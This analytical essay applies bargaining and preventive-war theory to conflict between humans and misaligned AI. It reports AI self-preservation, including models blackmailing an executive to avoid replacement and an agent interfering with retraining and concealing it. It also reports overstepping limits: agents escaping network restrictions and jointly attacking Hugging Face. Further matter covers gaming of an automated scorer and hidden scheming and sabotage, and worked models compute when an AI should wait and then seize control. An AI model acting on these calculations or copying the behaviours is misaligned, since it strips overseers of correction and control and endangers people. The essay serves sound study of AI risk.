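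*Hedging for Better Bets* finds that limited containment can help a declining state that doesn't know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. A hostile rival has reason to fake friendly behaviour if that would lead the declining state to drop its guard. Containment reduces what the rival gains by faking, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly goals. In this model, the declining state never rationally chooses preventive war while the rival's goals are uncertain, even when the shift in power is large. Debs and Monteiro study uncertainty about whether the rival is growing stronger, which can lead to war, whereas uncertainty about the rival's goals may be a reason to hold back.

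### Extending the vote as a guarantee

A lasting political concession can remove a group's need to attack while it is strong. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) uses this idea to explain why European elites gave poorer citizens the vote in the nineteenth century.

In their account, the poor can threaten revolution only occasionally, for instance in a year of economic crisis. The elite can promise to redistribute income, but it has no reason to keep doing so once the crisis passes. Suppose the poor can threaten revolution in one year out of ten, and that a revolution would permanently give them 30% of the disputed income. Even if the elite gave them all of that income in those years, they would receive only 10% on average, so they do better to revolt while they can.

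The vote solves this by changing who decides in ordinary years. If it gives the poor enough influence over taxes to secure 35% every year, they have no reason to revolt, and the elite keeps 65% instead of losing power altogether. The guarantee isn't perfect, because elites can later overthrow a democracy, but a coup, unlike a broken promise, would cause them losses.

The poor receive the vote as a guarantee because their strength is about to fade. Humans are in the same position relative to AI systems. Goldstein suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, which would give a share of power to the rising side. That might weaken an AI system's reasons for attacking humans, but by analogy with the vote, the guarantee should go to humans and keep protecting them after they have lost the strength to insist on it.

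### What carries over to humans and AI systems

The historical evidence supports the modest claim that expected shifts in power have given governments a motive to attack, and the studies with better measurements find that this motive raises the risk of war. The evidence does not give a probability that could be applied to AI, because there are few clear cases, scholars dispute the most important ones, and the data leave out shifts that the threat of war prevented.

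Goldstein also points out that a war between humans and AI systems would be unprecedented and involve new kinds of weapons. States have long experience of one another, and their leaders worry about how allies and voters will judge an unprovoked attack. Such worries would restrain humans much less from routinely shutting down an AI system.

The closest work on AI is about states fighting each other over it. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, use three scenarios to assess whether a state might go to war over AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They judge the probability low, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on such AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Both sides in their study are human governments, and AI shifts the power between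 them, so the estimate does not transfer to a conflict between humans and AI systems.

Another difference is that humans build the side whose power is rising. Germany could not cancel Russia's railway programme without a war, and Israel could not order Iraq to stop work on its reactor. Companies can decline to train a more capable AI system, and governments can forbid such training, while existing systems continue to run. Humans therefore have a way to stop the shift that most declining states lacked, but it works only if competing companies and countries all use it.

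## Why humans might act while AI systems are still weak

Humans who expect to lose power to misaligned AI systems can halt the move to more capable and independent AI while keeping the systems they already have. This is the mildest preventive act open to them. As with a preventive attack, the aim is to avoid bargaining from a weaker position later, but a halt destroys nothing that already exists and carries no risk of losing a fight.

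### When humans would halt

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a two-period model to work out when humans would halt. In the first period, humans and the AI side agree on how to divide a stock of resources. Humans then choose whether to halt. If they do, the first agreement stays in place. If they continue, the AI side becomes more capable and the two sides bargain again. By then, the AI side may need humans less, humans may have more to lose if bargaining fails, and the AI side may have more bargaining power, for instance because it acts faster.

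Humans halt if the second agreement would give them less than the first. Each of these three changes can lower the share they get but never raise it. So if humans would halt at one set of values, they would also halt at any higher set where the two sides still reach an agreement.

As an invented example, suppose that today's stake is 1 and humans get 0.6 of it. If development continues, the stake will grow to 10, but the AI side will be strong enough to take 95%, leaving humans with 0.5. Humans therefore halt development, and the AI side gets 0.4 instead of 9.5. A binding promise to leave humans 10% would give them 1 and the AI side 9, so both would do much better than under a halt. Any binding human share between 6% and 96% would be better for both. But nothing would hold the AI side to such a promise once it could take 95%.

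Mohseni calls a halt inefficient if some later division would leave at least one side better off and neither worse off. If the AI side could commit in the first period, it would offer such a division and humans would continue. Humans would then halt only if no such division existed, which in the illustration would mean that the later stake was smaller than today's. A halt does little harm to what already exists, but in the illustration the two sides together give up 9, nine times everything they now have.

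The growth needed to persuade humans to continue depends on who sets the later terms. In the illustration, the stake would have to grow twelvefold, since 5% of 12 is 0.6. In the earlier example, the AI side's chance of winning jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, and a fight destroys a fifth of the stake. If humans set the terms, they keep 0.92 before the jump and 0.6 after it, so the stake would have to grow by 53% to make up for the loss. If the AI side set the terms after the jump, humans would keep only 0.4, and the stake would have to grow by 130%.

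If there were no growth, humans in that example would halt to prevent even a tiny rise in the AI side's strength, because they would lose nothing by halting. Patient humans would attack only to prevent a rise of more than 0.25. Fear of decline can therefore justify a halt over a much smaller rise than would justify an attack.

A worked example of Mohseni's shows that humans can be more inclined to halt when the AI side cares about them to some extent. Alignment in this model is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI side gives to human welfare as opposed to its own goal. The AI side becomes 50 times as capable in the second period, and Mohseni tries 1,681 combinations of independence and bargaining power. Humans halt inefficiently in 65% of these combinations when alignment is 0, 86% when it is 0.8, 43% when it is 0.99, and none when it is 0.998 or higher. These percentages are shares of the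 chosen combinations, not probabilities.

Inefficient halts become more common at first because a weak, fairly well aligned AI side already leaves humans all the resources, so humans have more to lose. To keep humans as well off later, the AI side would have to leave them 30% of the resources. At that split, an extra unit of resources adds 100 to the AI side's own goal and only about 0.5 to human welfare, so an AI side with all the bargaining power would leave humans that much only if it gave their welfare about 200 times the weight of its own goal. The exact ratio depends on how one measures the two payoffs. The reasoning also assumes that humans look ahead, but people who benefit from helpful AI systems may expect the next ones to be helpful too.

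### Replacement as routine business

A company can replace a misaligned AI system without considering the balance of power, which someone would have to do before deciding on a halt. Salib and Goldstein point out that the company owns all of the system's time and all the money it earns, so any effort the system spends on its own goals is a loss to the company, even if it harms nobody. The loss grows as the system's work becomes more valuable. When a product doesn't do what they want, software companies typically release a better version and retire the old one, which isn't generally seen as an act of war. OpenAI, for example, announced in January 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT.

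If a company expected its AI systems never to become stronger, s would be zero and the condition for a preventive attack, s(1−d) > d, could not hold. The company would still replace misaligned systems, because better aligned ones earn more. Salib and Goldstein define "attack" broadly enough to include this replacement, even though no one in the company would have weighed the chances of a conflict.

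The company also has little reason to weigh those chances, because it keeps the gains from a better system but shares the risks with everyone else. If the old system resisted, the company would have the law and, almost certainly, the government on its side. A system planning to resist would have to account for everyone likely to intervene, and Salib and Goldstein think it might retaliate against all of them, possibly all of humanity.

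Suppose, again with invented numbers, that replacing the old system is worth 10 to the company but carries a 1% chance that the system retaliates and does damage worth 10,000. The expected damage is 100, ten times the gain. But if the company would bear only 1% of the damage, its own expected loss is 1, so it goes ahead with the replacement.

Replacing a weak AI system endangers nobody. Replacement becomes dangerous if companies keep the same routine as their systems grow stronger, because the routine never requires anyone to check whether it is still safe. A company that took the danger seriously might well act more harshly. Salib and Goldstein expect that a system humans had disabled only temporarily would regroup and strike back, so each side has reason to disable the other permanently.

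### What holds humans back

The most obvious drawback of a halt is the growth it gives up, and Mohseni's two-period model leaves out part of that loss, the benefits that would arrive between the two periods. Suppose that humans get 0.6 today, 0.9 in three years and 0.5 in five. They would do best to continue for three years and then halt. Krainin's declining states delay for the same reason, and humans could likewise misjudge when the damaging step will come. A capable AI system might make that mistake more likely, since Mohseni also finds that it has reason to hide its capability from people who would halt if they knew.

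Rivalry is probably a bigger obstacle. Suppose the humans in the first illustration are two companies that share whatever humans get. If both halt, each gets 0.3. If either continues, the AI side still grows stronger, and humans get 0.5 in total. If both continue, each gets 0.25, but a company that continues alone gets 0.4 and leaves its competitor 0.1. Each company gets more by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and end up with less than if both had halted. Two countries could be in the same position.

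*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI argues that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground to its competitors. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI now says it will argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Salib and Goldstein think it might be wise to forbid dangerous AI systems until alignment improves, but they see political, geostrategic and practical barriers to a ban.

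Continuing also harms some people sooner than others. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group controls the chips and other inputs that AI systems depend on. That group stays well off until the systems are almost independent, while everyone else loses out much earlier. The people most able to order a halt may therefore not need one until well after everyone else does.

Dependence on AI discourages shutting systems down more than it discourages a halt, which leaves existing systems running. As companies and governments hand over more of their work, switching a system off destroys more of what they have. This raises d, the share of the stake that an attack would destroy. If d is 0.2, patient humans who set the terms would attack if they expected the AI side's chance of winning to rise by more than 0.25. If d is 0.4, the expected rise would have to exceed 0.67. If the AI side's present chance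 of winning is 0.1 and d is above about 0.47, these humans would not attack even if they expected the AI side to become certain of winning.

AI developers may come to depend on AI systems sooner than most. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down. A company whose AI systems speed up its research loses more by stopping than it would have a few years earlier, and it also loses some of its lead.

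Finally, many people doubt that AI systems are agents at all. A government that regards them as tools sees no rising opponent and so has no preventive motive. Mohseni replies that bargaining theory can apply even if nobody explicitly negotiates. AI systems need only behave as if they had goals that can differ from ours. Each side must also be able to affect how well the other does, and the division of resources must depend on what each would have if cooperation ended.

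This is a good defence of using the model, but it may not persuade a minister, and whether humans act depends on what they believe. A company that doubts its AI systems are agents can also still replace them routinely, since it can retire a system without thinking of it as an opponent. If AI systems have no goals of their own, Mohseni treats the people who control them as the other party. A halt would then protect the public from a company or a government, but the people with the power to order it might be the same people it would restrain.

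### Why stopping late is harder

Humans who hold back for these reasons may find it much harder to stop a misaligned system later. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, considers three ways the United States could respond to an AI that had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. The options are damaging electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to compete with the rogue system or delete it.

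All three options look poor. Nobody can predict how much equipment the pulses would disable, because buildings provide a good deal of shielding. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. A complete internet shutdown is unlikely to work because the network has so many alternative routes. Even if it succeeded, it would only contain the AI, not remove it, and would severely disrupt essential services. Vermeer thinks the specialised programs are more likely to work, but they remain speculative, and a program independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape control.

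Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis is paramount. The study covers only measures with global reach that one country could take alone at short notice. It leaves out cutting power to particular data centres, for example, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. It is therefore evidence about the worst case, in which a system has already spread widely and can survive without human maintenance. It provides little evidence about how hard it would be to stop a system still confined to its developer's computers.

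In the bargaining model, delay lowers humans' chance of winning and raises the damage from trying. Suppose that shutting a system down early has a 99% chance of success and destroys 1% of the stake, which makes it worth 0.98 to humans. If they wait until they have only an even chance and the attempt would destroy 40% of the stake, attacking is worth 0.3. A settlement at that point would give them between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on who sets the terms, so an early shutdown is better for them than anything available later.

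A late attack may not be worth making even if the AI side is still growing stronger. If the AI side's chance of winning were about to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, patient humans who could still set the terms would keep 0.46 by conceding, compared with 0.3 from attacking. Humans who foresee this have a strong reason to act early, possibly before they know whether the system is misaligned. Better options for responding late would weaken that reason, because humans could then wait and find out. So the planning that Vermeer recommends might make a premature attack less likely as well as making a late response more effective.

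### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence of what a single developer can do. On September 20, an AI agent in one of its training runs got past network restrictions and reached the public internet, though OpenAI had meant it to use only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

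Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Humans evidently still had the power to stop the model in September, but they lacked a reliable way to do it quickly. OpenAI has since introduced a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

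The pause shows that one firm can stop briefly in spite of its competitors. OpenAI stopped to repair a failed safeguard so that training could continue. It was not trying to avoid a weaker position later, so the pause was not a preventive attack in the theory's sense. OpenAI's October 23 post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes how the company strengthened its containment and used its strongest models to look for ways out before resuming training.

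The pause also did little to change the expected shift in power, because it ended within about a month and did not bind any other company. A preventive halt would have to last long enough to change how strong AI systems eventually become.

OpenAI's more recent proposals come closer to that. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any training run of this kind on its most advanced models. The company's later post on shared safety checks goes further and proposes limits on how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before proceeding. Under such a rule, a developer might have to stop because of what its next system could do, even if nothing had yet gone wrong. But OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or what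 a developer would have to do to pass it.

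## Why an AI system might act early, and why it might wait

In the bargaining model, the rising side usually gains by waiting. In the earlier example of a jump from 0.1 to 0.5 at β = 0.9, attacking today is worth 0.08 to the AI side, while waiting one period is worth at least 0.36 if humans let it wait.

A misaligned AI system that understood this would try not to alarm anyone. It would do its work well, because people give useful systems more computing power and independence, and it would put off any conflict until it was more likely to win. An aligned system would also do its work well, so good behaviour by weak systems is poor evidence about what stronger ones will do.

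But this reasoning treats the AI side as a single, lasting party. In practice, particular models would have to do the waiting, and companies often replace a model within a year or two.

### One model can decline while AI as a whole rises

A developer may retrain a model, which could change its goals, or replace it with a successor that has different ones. Growth in AI power then does not advance the first model's goals. The model's chance of winning may rise for a while as the developer gives it more access, but it falls to zero when the developer retires it. Such a model therefore has the same reason to act early as any declining side, even though AI systems as a group are gaining power. Politicians who lock in a policy before they leave office, one of Powell's examples, are in a similar position.

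How much a model loses by being replaced depends on its goals. A model whose goal is to keep running would fail completely at that goal, but a model may lose nothing if it aims to bring about some state of the world and its successor has the same aim.

*Making deals with early schemers*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines this position in detail. A schemer is a misaligned AI that appears to cooperate while secretly working against its developer's safety efforts. Redwood calls a schemer "early" if it has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, whether by itself or through a successor. The group thinks a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once AI systems can do all AI research and development, because humans then lose much of their oversight.

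Redwood illustrates the position with an invented story set in 2028. A model called CoCo-Q wants power but knows that it could not take over its own company, let alone the world. It finds several security flaws in its data centre and judges that exploiting any of them is not worth the risk of getting caught. It limits itself to subtle sabotage, mostly of research that might expose it or change its goals. Nine months later the company deploys a stronger misaligned model, CoCo-R, and an AI takeover eventually follows.

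CoCo-Q would benefit from that takeover only if CoCo-R were willing to do something for it. The two models might have similar goals, but that wouldn't help a model that cares about itself. If training can produce many different goals that all lead to good performance, two misaligned models will probably have different ones. Developers could make a match even less likely by changing the training data between generations. CoCo-R might instead reward CoCo-Q for past help, but the two cannot agree on terms because CoCo-R does not exist yet.

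An early schemer's remaining option is to influence its successor's training. Redwood doubts that a model could succeed where its own developers had failed, especially since it would have to work in secret and with less feedback. It might not even know what it wanted the successor to value. Redwood's doubt seems the weakest part of the argument, because a model's opportunities depend on how much of the training it carries out. A model that runs the whole process has much more influence than one that only grades its successor's answers.

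If Redwood is right, an early schemer has a strong reason to act soon and almost no chance of succeeding. Later systems threaten its goals as well as human ones, which is partly why Redwood thinks the schemer might accept a deal to help humans guard against them. The group leaves open whether early schemers will exist, and its 1% figure is part of a definition, not a measurement of any model.

### When takeover is worth more than compliance

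Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (January 2026) uses a simple model to compare acting early with waiting. An AI system receives a reward of 1 in each period that it runs, and in each period humans permanently shut it down with probability h. The system can instead take control at once. It then loses that period's reward and incurs a one-off penalty, but nobody can shut it down afterwards.

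Complying is worth

1 / (1 − β(1−h)),

where β(1−h) is the weight on the next period after allowing for both impatience and the risk of shutdown. A successful takeover is worth β/(1−β) minus its cost. With β = 0.99 and h = 0.01, complying is worth about 50 and takeover is worth 99 minus its cost. The AI system therefore does better by taking over if the cost is below 48.75. If the damage takes the form of a permanent loss, the system would accept a d of up to about 0.49.

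Patience makes an AI system more likely to take over, just as it makes humans more likely to attack. If takeover costs nothing, it is the better choice when the system's patience, β, is above 1/(1+√h), where h is the risk of shutdown each period. This threshold is 0.91 for a 1% risk and 0.76 for a 10% risk. A system with β = 0.5 would not take over even at a 50% risk, because it puts too much weight on the reward it would give up today.

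Saklakov concludes that misaligned AI systems will almost always have an incentive to remove human control. This conclusion rests partly on a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that in a broad class of decision problems, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. But a system that would rather avoid shutdown may still be unwilling to attempt a takeover that could fail.

Saklakov's model assumes that takeover always succeeds. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown, and that an attempt has no other downside. An attempt is then worth 99p. At h = 0.01, the AI system prefers takeover to complying only if its chance of success is above 51%. At h = 0.1, complying is worth only about 9, so a chance of just over 9% is enough.

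The model also gives the system the same reward under human control as after a takeover. A misaligned system would probably spend most of its time under human control working for other people's goals. If it values that work at only 0.1 per period, complying at h = 0.01 is worth 5, and a chance of success just above 5% would justify a takeover attempt. But some goals take little power to satisfy. Redwood suggests that an AI might care about its own well-being, or about a cause such as animal welfare. Such a system might get most of what it wants from humans and have little to gain by taking over.

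### Waiting for a better chance

Saklakov's model also assumes that nothing changes over time. An AI system whose chance of success never improves should take over immediately or not at all. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that waiting could be better if the system became more capable. That case is more realistic if AI power is rising.

The following example uses invented numbers. The AI system still has β = 0.99, but its chance of success is 0.3 now and 0.6 from 20 periods on. A failed attempt again leads to immediate shutdown, while in a successful one the system loses only that period's reward. If the system waits, it keeps earning 1 per period unless humans shut it down first.

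| Risk of shutdown per period (h) | Never attack | Wait 20 periods, then attack | Attack now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67 | 61 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 56 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 14 | 30 |

If the chance of shutdown in each period is 1% (h = 0.01), the system does best by waiting and then attacking. The 20 periods of work are worth about 17. The later attempt is worth 0.6 × 99 = 59.4 when it happens, or about 40 today after discounting for the delay and the risk that humans shut the system down first. At h = 0.1, the system has only a 12% chance of surviving the 20 periods until its odds improve, so it does best by attacking now.

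With these numbers, the system never attacks if the risk of shutdown is below about 0.7% per period. Between 0.7% and 5%, it waits and then attacks. Above 5%, it attacks at once, so raising the risk of shutdown can cause an immediate attack by a system that would otherwise have waited.

Reducing the threat to the system can make a takeover more likely. At h = 0.1, the system attacks now and takes over with probability 0.3. At h = 0.01, it waits, with an 82% chance of surviving the wait and then a 60% chance of winning, so the probability of takeover rises to 0.49. Humans could lower that probability by using the extra time to discover the misalignment or strengthen their defences. Reducing h below 0.007 removes the system's reason to attack, but humans would then have to leave a system they may distrust running almost indefinitely.

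The calculation changes again if the system will be replaced. Suppose that h = 0.01, but the developer will certainly replace the system after 20 periods, and its successor will get the 0.6 chance of taking over. Waiting is worth about 17 to the first system, plus up to 40 depending on how far it shares the successor's goals. Attacking now is worth 30, so the first system should wait only if it values a successor's victory at least a third as much as its own.

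The same numbers explain why Redwood's early schemers would stay quiet. With a 1% chance of success, attacking today is worth about 1, much less than the 17 from working until replacement. Even a system that doesn't care about its successor would need about a 17% chance of success before attacking became the better choice. The models most likely to act early are therefore those that have a real chance of success and expect to lose it.

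Such attempts would often fail, and a failed attempt would warn humans of the danger. If a series of misaligned models had different goals and each expected to be replaced, several might well try and fail before one succeeded. Models that trusted their successors to share their goals could all wait, and humans might get no warning.

### What models do when they face replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes experiments on how models respond to a threat of replacement. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, each model had instructions to promote American interests. It learned that the company was moving to a more global approach and would replace it later that day with a model that supported this approach. It also learned that the executive behind the change was having an affair.

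Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some others did so much less often, including GPT-4o (15%) and Qwen3-235B (9%). Llama 4 Maverick made no such threats at first, but it blackmailed the executive in 12% of runs after a small change to the prompt.

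The researchers also tested the two pressures separately. Some models behaved harmfully when the company's aims conflicted with their instructions, even if the company had no plan to replace them. Some also behaved harmfully when they faced replacement by a better-performing model with the same priorities. The second result is more relevant here because the successor would have continued the same work. It suggests that some models acted to keep themselves running, although they may also have been playing the role the scenario seemed to call for. No model behaved harmfully when neither pressure was present.

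These scenarios left the models with almost nothing to lose. In Saklakov's model, if shutdown is certain after the current period, complying is worth 1, and attempting a takeover is worth more if its chance of success is above about 1%. The experiments therefore show that models may resist when shutdown is imminent, but not whether they would wait if waiting offered better odds. Anthropic also designed the emails to suggest that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody else could intervene in time. Models generally preferred ethical ways to pursue their goals when these were available. Blackmailing one executive to delay a replacement is also a much smaller step than ending humans' ability to shut AI systems down.

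Anthropic has since worked on this behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that it surfaced in Claude 4, the first model family whose alignment the company assessed during training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

Lynch and colleagues also found new failures in more recent models. In one scenario, an AI agent manages a training run that will alter another model. The agent has objected that the change would remove that model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project's leaders have overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once. The other ten models never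 concealed interference, but each interfered openly in 2 to 13 runs.

In this scenario, the agents were protecting another model from retraining. Redwood argues that successive models will make poor allies because their goals will differ, but concern for other models' welfare could still lead them to cooperate. If so, shutting down or retraining one system might provoke resistance from others that faced no threat themselves.

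Lynch and colleagues warn against reading too much into the rates. They looked for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may mean only that the scenario was less suited to making that model fail. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also suggested that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to tell whether suspecting a test made a difference.

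Evidence from real use is less alarming about long-term aims. *Progress Report* (2026), from the independent evaluation group METR, summarises a study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. But the agents could not have kept an unauthorised operation running against a determined effort to shut it down. A patient misaligned system would probably not have tried with so little chance of success, so the absence of known attempts is only weak evidence that no such system existed.

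### Coordination among OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI carried out a large unauthorised operation during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's designers estimate that they had unintentionally made 30–40% of its targets impossible to break into by the permitted route. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

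According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of these were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

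The agents organised themselves without a human telling them to. They formed teams, assigned tasks, developed rules for vetoing risky actions, and later began signing messages to prevent impersonation. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The system often worked badly. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. Still, METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

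This incident is evidence against the objection that scattered AI systems could never coordinate well enough to threaten humans. Many agents acting together may have a much better chance of winning than any one of them alone. But the agents in this case were mostly copies of the same model with similar problems to solve, so the incident is weaker evidence about whether models with different goals would cooperate.

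METR also examined why agents joined the attack. It used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
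| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures are rough because METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and relied for much of its analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. It is still fairly clear that most of the agents wanted to pass the test and hoped to learn how to fool the scorer.

To help the others, some agents gave up their own chance of passing and ran experiments that were likely to end their runs. Recruiters looked for volunteers that had little time left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent that expected disqualification reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This behavior fits the timing calculation, in which a system that expects little from carrying on loses little by making a risky attempt. It fits less well with Saklakov's picture of a system that values its own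 continued operation above all.

The agents also cooperated with their successors. The one that started the main message board passed its research to a newer agent with the same task and more resources. Redwood doubts that successive misaligned models could count on this kind of help, but cooperation was easy here because the two agents had the same goal. Training may also have encouraged cooperation, since one researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

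The incident shows that agents can pursue a goal for days in ways that harm outsiders, using means they know are unauthorised, but not that they wanted to avoid replacement or hold power after the test. Many sought infrastructure and credentials, which would be useful for almost any goal, but they seem to have wanted them for cheating. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid human detection. A handful considered alerting humans, but none did.

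The investigation could not determine what other goals the agents had. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also focused on a single week, although OpenAI says agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after that week.

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, so the investigators could not question it. A system with long-term goals would have had good reason to avoid behaviour so likely to get it shut down. The agents' recklessness is some evidence that their goals did not extend beyond the test, but a more patient model might have behaved well throughout and never come to METR's attention.

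## How fear of being attacked first can start a conflict

A misaligned AI system that would do best by waiting may still attack at once if it expects humans to shut it down. In the earlier example of a jump from 0.1 to 0.5, with d = 0.2 and β = 0.9, humans have a preventive motive. The AI would rather wait, because reaching the next period is worth 0.36 to it. But if it recognises the humans' motive, it will expect them to attack, which gives it a preemptive motive to attack first.

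This motive is stronger the more a side gains by moving first. Suppose striking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, and letting the other side strike first lowers it by f. If f = 0.05, the AI side gets 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 by striking first and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 if humans strike first. It should then attack if it thinks humans are more than 75% likely to attack. At f = 0.1, that threshold falls to about 56%. Humans can work this out too, so they have a preemptive motive as well as a preventive one. If f is zero, the AI side loses nothing by letting humans move first, so fear of an attack gives it no reason to act.

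### The first-strike condition

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Both would gain from a deal to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep it. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate against the one who broke the deal.

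In the bargaining model, a division is stable only if neither side would do better by striking first. The AI side must get at least (p+f)(1−d), and humans must get at least (1−p+f)(1−d). These add up to (1+2f)(1−d). If the sum is more than 1, no division can satisfy both sides, which happens when

2f(1−d) > d.

If conflict would destroy a fifth of the stake (d = 0.2), no stable deal exists once striking first adds more than 0.125 to a side's chance of winning (f > 0.125). Suppose each side would otherwise have an even chance of winning (p = 0.5). At f = 0.1, each side needs at least 0.48 of the stake to have no reason to attack first, so the AI side's share must be between 0.48 and 0.52. At f = 0.15, each side needs at least 0.52, and no division of the stake can give both sides that much.

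Whether a deal is stable depends on the total of the gain from striking first and the loss from being struck first, so the two need not be equal. For example, a system that still runs only on its developer's computers might have no chance of winning if engineers act first and a 0.3 chance if it first copies itself elsewhere. The difference is above the limit of 0.25, so no deal is stable, even though the system would probably lose.

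Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another shift in power, as do Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007). If humans hold back today, the AI side's chance of winning rises from p−f to p+f without any change in its abilities.

The two kinds of shift add up. Patient humans gain f by striking first now, and if they wait they will have to offer the AI side enough to stop it from striking first later. If humans set the terms, they do better by attacking when

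(s+2f)(1−d) > d.

With d = 0.2, s + 2f has to be above 0.25. An expected rise of 0.15 in the AI side's chance of winning (s) would not be enough alone, nor would a first-strike advantage of 0.06 (f), but together they give 0.27. A modest preventive motive can therefore become dangerous if striking first also gives an advantage.

Only some offensive advantages have this effect. Fearon shows that if moving first only reduces the attacker's losses, the bargaining range narrows but no commitment problem arises. If a technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, sides that care most about survival may become less willing to fight.

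He also doubts that preemption alone explains many wars. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range. With d = 0.2, each side can overrate its chance of winning by up to 12.5 percentage points before the range closes if f = 0, but by only 2.5 points if f = 0.1. The 1914 example is less reassuring for AI, because each new generation of systems could change the value of a surprise attack.

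### The attack-or-ignore game

Salib and Goldstein use a simpler model without bargaining. Humans and the AI side each choose whether to attack the other side or "ignore" it, which means pursuing their own goals without trying to disable it.

| | AI side attacks | AI side ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI side 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AI side 5,000 | 3,000 each |

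The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side ignores, a side gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. If the other side attacks, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring. Attacking is better in both cases, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both ignored.

The stakes are high because the game assumes that the winner takes everything that survives the conflict and that every attack aims at permanent defeat, since anything less would invite a counterattack. For example, an AI system that killed one chief executive to prevent a shutdown would face reprisals from a much larger group of people.

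Salib and Goldstein base their payoffs on four assumptions: attacking can benefit the attacker, attacks destroy some value, attacking is better than having to defend, and mutual attacks destroy more than a one-sided attack. These assumptions are reasonable, but they do not by themselves produce a prisoner's dilemma. Under their payoffs, a lone attacker also always wins. A one-sided attack destroys a sixth of the total stake of 6,000, and f, in the notation used here, is 0.5, which is five times the value needed to rule out a stable deal at that level of destruction.

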